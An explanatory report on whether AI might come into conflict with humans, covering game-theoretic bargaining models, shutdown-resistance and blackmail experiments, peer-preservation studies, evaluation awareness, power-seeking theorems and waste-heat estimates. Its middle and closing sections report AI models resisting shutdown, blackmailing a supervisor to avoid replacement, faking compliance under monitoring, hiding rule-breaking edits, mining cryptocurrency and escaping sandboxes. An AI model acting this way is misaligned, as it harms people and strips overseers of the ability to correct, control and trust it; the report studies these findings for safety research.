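If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice. Both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on their order, and in particular on the assumption that a surprise attack leaves the attacker better off than peace would.

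Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find that it works only for some payoffs. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience as attractive to the AI as fighting, and still keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. This is possible if they get 5,000 from exploiting an AI that doesn't resist, but not if they get 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would respect such a right once they had to give up a lot to do so.

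Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if an AI broke it. But they could enforce ordinary trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. Property rights would stop anyone from confiscating what the AI earned, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

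In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, both have earned 5,001, slightly more than either could have gained from a surprise attack. Some evidence suggests that trade also promotes peace among people. They cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

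In the model, granting these rights makes peace an equilibrium but does not guarantee it. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by offering to trade. Whether either side chooses peace depends on trust. If peace is worth 5,001, a side should choose it only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below about one in 1,000. If there is time for twice as many trades, that threshold rises to about 83%.

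The total value of future trade may also be limited. Salib and Goldstein say that giving later trades less weight would generally just mean that more of them were needed to outweigh a surprise attack. But if each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than a surprise attack. An AI might reasonably give later trades less weight if it expected people to replace it or withdraw its rights.

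The model also leaves out what the AI could do alone after a successful attack. The AI gets 5,000 and the model ends there, although the AI could use what it had seized to produce more. Trade is worth keeping for the AI only if people add something that it couldn't produce with fewer resources on its own. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labor becomes worthless to AI. They think this could take much longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do simple work, so that it could spend its own time on something more valuable.

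### More players and more rounds

One criticism is that the original game has only two players, who each make one decision, while humanity is not a single player. One company would usually decide whether to shut down an AI. Because that company bears only a small part of the risk, it might attack when humanity as a whole would not. A rival company or government might also offer the AI protection. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI can be treated as one player because millions of copies with identical goals would act much like a single system if they could coordinate. That is less plausible if several companies build different systems, which might not trust one another enough to fight together.

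More detailed models can give different results, especially if the two sides already depend on each other when the dispute begins. Suppose that an AI needs people to maintain its power plants and people need the AI to run their economy, so a surprise attack is worth only 2,500 to either side. Peace is then an equilibrium even in a single round, but each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one in three. The dependence also has to be mutual. If only people depend on the AI, the AI still gains 5,000 from a surprise attack and does better by attacking whatever people do. People can work this out, so they attack too.

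In many repeated games, people cooperate because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation in the next round, but Fearon points out that this fails when the first betrayal can eliminate the victim. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an attacker would lose all its future trade even if the victim could not retaliate, so the proposal works only while that trade is worth more than everything an attack would bring.

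AI systems might also be able to make promises that governments can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes systems that commit themselves to a bargaining strategy and let the other side verify it. The model is about bargaining between AI systems, but an AI that could do this with people might prevent the broken promise in the two-period example. The same ability could also leave both sides unable to back down from incompatible demands, such as 70% for one and 50% for the other.

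### Which AI systems the model covers

Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. People can turn off a much weaker system. He thinks a vastly stronger one would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants, since the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows.

For a case in between, suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.999 and the war would cost it 0.001 of the pot. A deal is still possible, but by the formula the AI won't accept less than 0.998, so people can keep at most 0.002. They might live comfortably on that if the pot included the resources of the whole solar system, but if it was only the Earth's farmland, most of them would starve even without a war.

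A war also need not end in extinction. In Fearon's model the winner takes the disputed resources, and in Salib and Goldstein's it permanently disempowers or destroys the loser. An AI could win in either sense without killing everyone. Goldstein also imagines a civil war in a weak country that leaves AI systems in control of one state while humans still govern the others. And people might win, as they probably would if they attacked early in the two-period example. The bargaining model therefore explains how two sides could fight even though both would prefer peace, but not why the AI would win or then kill the survivors.

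### Measuring, capping and including AI

If disagreement about the odds could cause a war, measuring them better should make one less likely. Goldstein recommends testing the abilities that would matter in a conflict, running war games involving AI, and doing more research on how AI systems reach their decisions. These would help only if the AI couldn't hide its abilities during the tests. Accurate measurement could also make war more likely. In the two-period example, both sides know the odds exactly, and people attack because they know the AI's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.9.

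To solve that problem, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. If the AI's chance of winning stayed at 0.2, people would have no reason to attack early. But competing companies and governments would all have to accept the limit, and each would gain by secretly breaking it. An AI that wanted to become more capable would also have a reason to resist, so the limit itself could lead to conflict.

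Trade might help if governments can't impose a limit. In the two-period example, it would have to add more than 0.2 to what people can expect from peace. But an AI that owned property could spend its earnings on more computing power, so each trade might strengthen its position in the next dispute. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to outweigh this kind of problem, which is plausible if people become much richer before the AI becomes much stronger.

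Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or helping them establish a democratic state, because democracies almost never go to war with one another. The evidence for this comes entirely from states run by humans and may not apply to voters who can copy themselves. If every copy had a vote, AI systems could outnumber people at the next election and take control of the government legally. If they had no vote, or only a fixed share of the votes, they would have less reason to settle disputes through elections.

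## What tests show about self-protection in current AI models

The arguments about fear and war assume that an AI would act to stop people from turning it off. Researchers have tested existing language models for this behavior. In most tests, a model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands on a computer or send emails as well as write text. Partway through its work, it learns that it is about to be shut down or replaced.

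### Palisade's shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported the best-known of these experiments in 2025. As Thorstad describes the published study, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of math problems. Each model ran a short command to receive each new problem. Partway through, it received a message warning that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

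The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to solve the problems and had no reason to think that the shutdown would do more than interrupt them.

Schlatter's team then told the models to allow the shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

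Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs in which the models had permission to shut down. Without that permission, the three most capable models resisted nearly every time, and a company that gives an AI a job may not think to mention shutdown. All three models are now more than a year old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the models people use today.

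### The dispute over unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect a series of problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down, so a model that obeyed could never submit its answers.

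| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced with a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice came only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

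The last two rows are the most informative, because a model that strongly valued its own survival should have resisted at least sometimes in both. One adds a threat to the model's existence, and the other keeps the shutdown but removes the conflict with the task. With the clearer instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 of their runs each.

Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. If its true rate of resistance were above about 0.3%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. That limit applies only to this wording and task, and the researchers did not claim that their instructions would work everywhere.

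The 93% in the first row is not a rate of sabotage, because the DeepMind researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to submit answers early. Palisade counted only the runs in which a model kept working past the point where it should have shut down.

Gemini's written reasoning fits their explanation. In the runs where it had a warning and still didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its work. It also wrote that the notice might be part of the challenge. This appeared in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of the smaller number with one.

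Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. When the DeepMind researchers ran Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than their own instructions. One difference is that the DeepMind instructions explained how to shut down. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands because it treated this as the way to accept shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as a failure too.

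One of Palisade's researchers replied that the two teams largely agreed. The researcher said the behavior came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed the models wanted to survive. The researcher added that showing a behavior exists is useful but doesn't explain it, and that people still understand too little about how training shapes what models try to do.

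The remaining dispute is whether this explanation is reassuring. Omohundro's chess robot didn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown either, and a model that gets around a shutdown script to finish its math problems is doing much the same thing. One critic of the DeepMind analysis made this point and added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might discover.

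One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the source of the goal matters. If a model only pursues the task in its current instructions, the user can put a limit in those instructions, and better models should understand the limit better. A model that had acquired a lasting goal in training might ignore the limit. The critic thought this made little difference, since a model that newly concludes in each session that it should protect itself is about as dangerous as one that has a lasting goal of doing so.

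For the models tested, the evidence favors the DeepMind researcher's view, because a sentence or two of instructions eliminated the behavior. But this fix requires knowing which instructions to write. The researcher accepted that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would probably not have been enough in this test, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended.

Unclear instructions can also weaken human control, even when nobody has threatened the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as covering security alerts from the company's monitoring system, so it disabled them.

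### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues, tested models in a situation where they could harm a person. In the version that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could work out from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

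The model might have done this because of the threat to itself, or because the shutdown would have kept it from achieving a goal in its instructions. To find out which, the researchers removed the goal and told the models that their replacement would have exactly the same priorities but perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. In the reverse test, a model's goal conflicted with the company's plans but nobody was going to replace it, and some models still acted against the company.

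Blackmail by models with no assigned goal is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, so it is better evidence of self-protection than anything in the shutdown tests. But the models' reasoning was inconsistent. Some concluded that they had been good for the company, so removing them must be bad for it. Some doubted that the replacement would have the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

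The DeepMind result may differ from this one because its models had received a direct order to shut down, and all three did so without resistance once they had finished their work. The models in the blackmail test read about their replacement in email, and nobody had asked them to accept it. Both results would make sense if models generally obey a clear order to shut down but have some tendency to protect themselves without one.

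Another possibility is that the models were completing a story. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, and an inbox containing little besides an affair and a deadline resembles the setup for a blackmail plot. One of Anthropic's findings counts against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can also write that a situation is real as part of playing a role.

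### Protecting other models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another AI. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of their scenarios, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Decommissioning it would have shut down the other AI.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three Chinese systems. Nobody told the models to protect anything. They learned only that another AI existed and how it had behaved toward them in the past. All eight sometimes protected it, by introducing deliberate errors into their answers, disabling a shutdown process, pretending to comply when they expected monitoring, or trying to copy the other model to an outside server. They did this more often for a cooperative AI, but also for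 one they recognized as uncooperative. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in the most extreme case.

Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested two explanations for why the models protected another AI. The models might be copying a human tendency to protect others, learned from human writing, or they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A drive to complete tasks doesn't explain the behavior well, because protecting the other AI meant disobeying the user. The usual argument for self-preservation doesn't explain it well either, since a model can decommission a server whether or not another AI survives.

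If the second explanation is right, the finding is partly good news, because the same aversion might extend to people. But it would still make AI harder for humans to control. AIs are commonly used to monitor other AIs, and a monitor that protects the AI it watches could miss the behavior people most need to know about. The models also protected themselves more strongly when another AI was present, so tests like Palisade's, which study one model at a time, may underestimate resistance where many agents work together.

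### Rule-breaking in service of a task

Developers also report on self-protection in system cards, the documents they publish about testing a new model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first considered too dangerous to release publicly, describes early versions that broke rules and hid it. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, one version gave itself permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to change, then removed the evidence. The model described the removal as innocent tidying, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words labeled it "cleanup to avoid detection".

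Anthropic was fairly confident that the model behaved this way because it was trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means, not because it had an unrelated hidden goal. It also said cover-ups were extremely rare, and the final version seems to have behaved better. Anthropic's explanation is close to the one DeepMind researchers gave for the shutdown tests, but confusion about instructions can't account for the concealment. A model that hides a change is acting as if people would undo it if they found out. This is a very limited form of threat perception, and it can arise from an ordinary coding job.

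### When a model suspects a test

All of these experiments put models in invented situations, and newer models are increasingly likely to notice, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discusses the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

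A model that considers the possibility of a test may still decide that the situation is real, or behave the same way in either case. How often it considers this possibility still matters, because a model could comply with shutdown whenever the thought occurs to it and resist otherwise. If the thought occurred in 96% of test episodes but only 15% of real jobs, that model would resist shutdown in 4% of the tests and 85% of the real jobs.

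Anthropic had a second AI review Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But the blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or whether they became safer or more dangerous.

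OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of what one might expect from models that think they are being tested. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

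This seems to be because many of the models misunderstood the purpose of the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. Models that thought they had to resist malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning itself for one of those instructions. The study matched tests with real cases only approximately, but Gemini's reasoning about the shutdown notice suggests a similar mistake. Test awareness may therefore have made the models Palisade tested look more resistant to shutdown than they would be in real use.

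Tests could also understate self-protection. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers can detect. A misaligned model might then hold back in a test to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. A model that was good at protecting itself would accept shutdown in a laboratory, because resisting there would likely lead to retraining.

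Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't seem to have complied only to look safe. A model with that motive would have had the same reason to comply before it received clear instructions, but Gemini did so in just 7% of those runs. This argument is much weaker for a model like Mythos 5.2, which nearly always considers whether it is being tested. If such a model passed Palisade's test perfectly, it would be hard to tell whether it accepted shutdown or had recognized a famous experiment.

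OpenAI found that models with better scores on its test tended to do better in real use, so tests are useful for comparing models. They are less reliable for estimating how often a model would resist shutdown outside the laboratory.

### From avoiding shutdown to fearing humanity

Even if models behaved in real use as they have in every test so far, they would still be far from regarding humanity as a danger to remove. In the shutdown tests, a model gets around a script that would turn it off so that it can answer a few more math problems. The problems soon run out, and then it has no reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. An AI that treated people in general as a threat would need a goal that lasted much longer. It would also have to expect interference from people who had never interfered with it, and prefer eliminating them to hiding from them or persuading them.

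The blackmail test comes closer, because the model identifies a particular person as an obstacle and harms him. But blackmail works only on someone who is alive and able to cancel the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues also tested a more extreme, deliberately artificial scenario in which a model could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert, and many models did. This is disturbing evidence that a model may accept one person's death when it has few other ways to avoid replacement, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model would treat the billions of people who have no plans to replace it.

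Behavior outside invented scenarios is more informative about this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the episode developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and did not see humans as obstacles to overcome.

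## How an AI's need for resources could make Earth unlivable

An AI that doesn't see people as obstacles could still kill them by using the resources they need to live. As Omohundro and Bostrom argued, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so even an AI indifferent to people may have a reason to gather as much of both as it can.

### How resource use could kill people

An AI might take something that people need, for example by covering farmland with solar panels or diverting rivers to cool its computers. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* describes an extreme case in which an AI surrounds the sun with energy collectors and life on Earth freezes.

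An AI could also use living things as fuel or raw material. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". But living things don't contain much energy compared with sunlight. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an average square meter of land holds roughly 100 million joules of energy in living matter and receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. A solar panel that captured a fifth of that light would collect as much energy in 50 days as the AI could get by burning everything that grew there, and the panel would then keep producing energy.

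Human bodies would add almost nothing to an AI's energy supply. If each contains about 700 million joules, all eight billion together hold less energy than Earth absorbs from the sun in a minute. An AI in a great hurry might still burn forests for energy. Soares suggests that even a slight head start would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

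Finally, heat and pollution from an AI's industry could make Earth unlivable. Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, called this more plausible and much more important than collectors around the sun. Writers on the subject increasingly stress it because it needs fewer assumptions. The AI doesn't have to want anything that people have or be able to enclose a star. It also doesn't have to find isolated communities, which might survive a war or a pandemic but depend on the same climate as everyone else.

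### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration of resource competition, from 2003, is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It deceives people, gathers resources and eventually turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

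The goal of making paperclips is harmless in itself but has no upper limit. If every additional paperclip is an improvement and nothing else matters, the AI never has enough metal and has no reason to leave any for people. But Bostrom didn't predict that anyone would build such a machine, and his example is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one. Today's language models don't obviously maximize any single quantity.

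The danger to people from a paperclip-making AI would come mainly from its mines, smelters and power plants, though the example can suggest that the AI would kill people for the material in their bodies. All the human bodies in the world contain only about 30,000 tons of iron, which the steel industry produces in less than ten minutes, so an AI that wanted metal would do much better to dig mines. The danger would be much the same if the AI were making something other than paperclips.

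### How much industry would overheat the planet

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) studied how long a civilization could keep increasing its energy use before this heat made an Earth-like planet uninhabitable. The estimate below is this report's own calculation, using their inputs and formula.

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square meter, which averages 340 over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square meter, or 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts in total. That is about 6,000 times human energy use, so the heat from human machines is currently negligible.

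If AI-run industry grew until it added 10% to the heat Earth gets from the sun, it would use 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, about 600 times as much as humanity uses now. An industry that began at the size of today's whole economy would get there in about nine doublings, which would multiply its size by 512.

A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. To get rid of 10% more heat, Earth would have to warm from its present average of about 288 kelvin until it radiated 10% more:

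288 × (1.1<sup>1/4</sup> − 1) ≈ 7.

The planet would therefore warm by about 7°C. The same formula gives the heat needed to reach the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

| Warming | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's human energy use | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 9% | 9 | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide, if the warming is fast |
| 12°C | 18% | 10 | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
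| 42°C | 72% | 12 | Loss of much of the planet's water |

Warming of 7°C would probably cause mass death through failed harvests, but the coldest regions would still be habitable. Extinction becomes much more likely if the growth continues, and the last row is only about three doublings away.

These figures leave out feedbacks, such as changes in the atmosphere that trap more heat. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a climate model's forecast for the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming from waste heat, while the model gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. If the same ratio held on a much larger scale, 7°C would become roughly 8.5 to 10.5°C. However, the formula gives the planet's eventual temperature, which it would take longer to reach because the oceans would absorb a lot of heat first.

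The time available depends on how fast the industry grows. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year, and at that rate nine doublings would take more than 300 years. At 15% a year they would take a little over 40 years. If the industry doubled every year, they would take nine years, and there would be very little warning. The heat would go from enough to cause less than half a degree of warming to enough to cause 7°C in four years.

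AI's electricity demand has been growing by roughly 15% a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate that at this rate waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But they apply AI's growth rate to all human energy use from the start, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. AI's electricity use, starting from about 50 billion watts, would have to double 18 times to add 10% to Earth's heat, which would take more than 80 years at 15% a year.

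Present trends don't make waste heat an urgent danger. It would become one if AI-run factories, power plants and computers multiplied very fast, with machines building most of the next machines. Competition between AI systems could drive such rapid growth. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover was a conflict between powerful AI systems, because growing a few days faster could give one of them a much larger share of everything.

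The industry would also need an energy source. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, all the remaining coal, oil and natural gas would last less than two years at 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, and the carbon dioxide from burning them would do far more damage than the waste heat. Fusion fuel from seawater would last for tens of millions of years, but nobody has built a commercial fusion plant yet.

Solar power adds less heat because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam's equations imply that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they collected. To add 10% to Earth's heat, such panels would have to cover about 23% of its surface, an area equal to about four-fifths of its land. If the AI put the panels on land, they would displace people's farms before the heat became deadly.

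Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth first, including expensive electricity, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. These are good reasons to doubt that companies will keep expanding at 15% a year for a century. They would matter less to AI systems that could build their own power plants. But such systems could also move their industry into space, where its heat would not warm Earth, if they were willing to spend the resources.

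### What mathematicians have proved about resources

The waste-heat calculation shows what an enormous industry would do to Earth, but it doesn't show that an AI would want one. Some researchers have tried to support that claim with theorems.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions, one of which contains people. At each step, the AI spends resources on actions in different regions, and some actions produce more resources. The AI scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and always chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to the human region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there.

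Suppose the AI can score at most 100 without resources from the human region. It also has a plan that takes resources from that region, recovers everything it spent to get them, and uses the surplus to score 110 elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then includes extracting resources from the human region. They extend the result to an AI whose score depends slightly on what happens there. If events in the human region can change its total by at most 5 points, the AI still extracts resources, because 110 is more than 105. If they can change it by 15 points, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will.

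The theorem is a good reply to people who say an AI would ignore Earth because space contains so much more energy. The AI can use both, so the energy in space protects people only if collecting Earth's resources would use more than it yields. But the theorem doesn't show that the AI would harm anyone. Extracting resources could mean buying electricity, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an AI to trade with people as long as it gains more by trading than by using force.

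They also describe a toy universe made of zeros and ones, in which the AI wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a digit to get energy or spend energy to change a zero into a one. If it is indifferent to the human region and has enough zeros to change elsewhere, it burns every digit there, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns digits there into ones and burns the rest. In both cases it destroys the original pattern, which the people living there would have wanted to keep. An AI that cares about Earth may therefore still be unsafe, because it may care about the wrong features.

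The proofs assume that the AI can find the best plan and knows exactly what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can do this. They argue that a powerful AI with only approximately perfect planning would probably still strip a region of resources if it could work out how. Their model also treats the AI as separate from its surroundings and handles rival AI systems only crudely.

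Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, counted how many goals make it best to keep options open. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined power as roughly the reward an agent could earn from its present state, averaged over many possible goals.

For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or continue and choose between two others. If the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to arrange the rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in two arrangements, and continuing is better in the other four. If continuing led to a choice of 1,000 states, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

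Turner and colleagues prove similar results for much more complicated environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who dies is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favor survival in the long run. Their theorems guarantee only that "most" means at least half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise this minimum to three-quarters in a small example and suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

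The results apply to agents that behave optimally in a world with finitely many states, and they require a kind of symmetry, in which the options that follow one choice include a copy of those that follow the other. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. However, they conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents with long-term goals tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The best-known theorems about power are therefore mainly about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and provide less direct support for the idea that an AI would consume a planet.

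### Objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers an agent with randomly chosen desires, but reaches more modest conclusions. Such an agent tends to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep its options open. None of these is the same as wanting unlimited resources. In a draft, Gallow wrote that we shouldn't think such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

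One reader objected that Gallow's models included nothing like gathering resources now to use later, which is the subject of the original argument. In discussing the draft, Gallow described two opposing tendencies. An early move that opens up more choices begins more plans, so it has more chances to be part of the best one. But those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against the move. Gallow had no idea which tendency would be stronger. The answer probably depends on the situation, and an AI that could take resources with little risk would have less reason to avoid taking them.

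Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an AI's other goals may count against seeking power, just as they may count against avoiding shutdown. He would find more money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. We therefore can't tell how far an AI would go to get power just from knowing that power is useful for most goals.

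Thorstad also objects to counting goals as though nobody had chosen them. Developers try to pick good goals, so we can't infer how often they will fail from the fact that most arrangements of rewards are dangerous. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage dangerous behavior. That may be true, but the theorems don't prove it. Thorstad adds that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so we can't assume that a much more capable system would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering everyone. It might understand this and not care, but that would also need an argument.

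Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A government may want power without wanting to destroy every competitor, partly because it may care at least a little about people abroad.

These objections are stronger against the idea that an AI would deliberately take everything than against the idea that it would cause harm through by-products such as pollution. Many people who would never rob a bank drive cars whose exhaust harms strangers, because each trip does very little damage and giving up the car would be inconvenient. An AI with ordinary scruples might build one more power plant for the same reason. But it would be much harder to overlook that the planet was about to become uninhabitable, so this comparison supports a prediction of serious pollution better than one of extinction.

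### AI systems that took resources nobody offered

There is some evidence that current AI systems acquire resources without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers that researchers were using to train ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. The researchers first treated it as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. But the alerts kept returning, so they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running commands.

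The researchers found that the agent had used some of the processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Its instructions hadn't mentioned these activities, and its tasks didn't require them. They called these actions "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools by trial and error.

There is only weak evidence that ROME wanted money or computing power to help it achieve some other goal. The researchers didn't report the agent's reasons, how much it mined, or any attempt to spend the proceeds. Mining also used computing power that would otherwise have gone to its own training. An agent that learns by trial and error tries many actions, and this one may have been copying commands from its training data. The case is good evidence that an agent can divert resources without anyone asking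 it to, but not that ROME had a plan for them.

Other agents seem to have had clearer reasons. During the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the OpenAI agents worked hard to get better internet access. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said they often did things like this because it might be useful to the group later, without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. This is much closer to what Omohundro predicted.

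Anthropic has measured a related behavior in its own models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

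The tests gave Mythos 5 unusually strong incentives to behave this way, so the 39% figure does not estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use. But the model also broke rules outside Anthropic's sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

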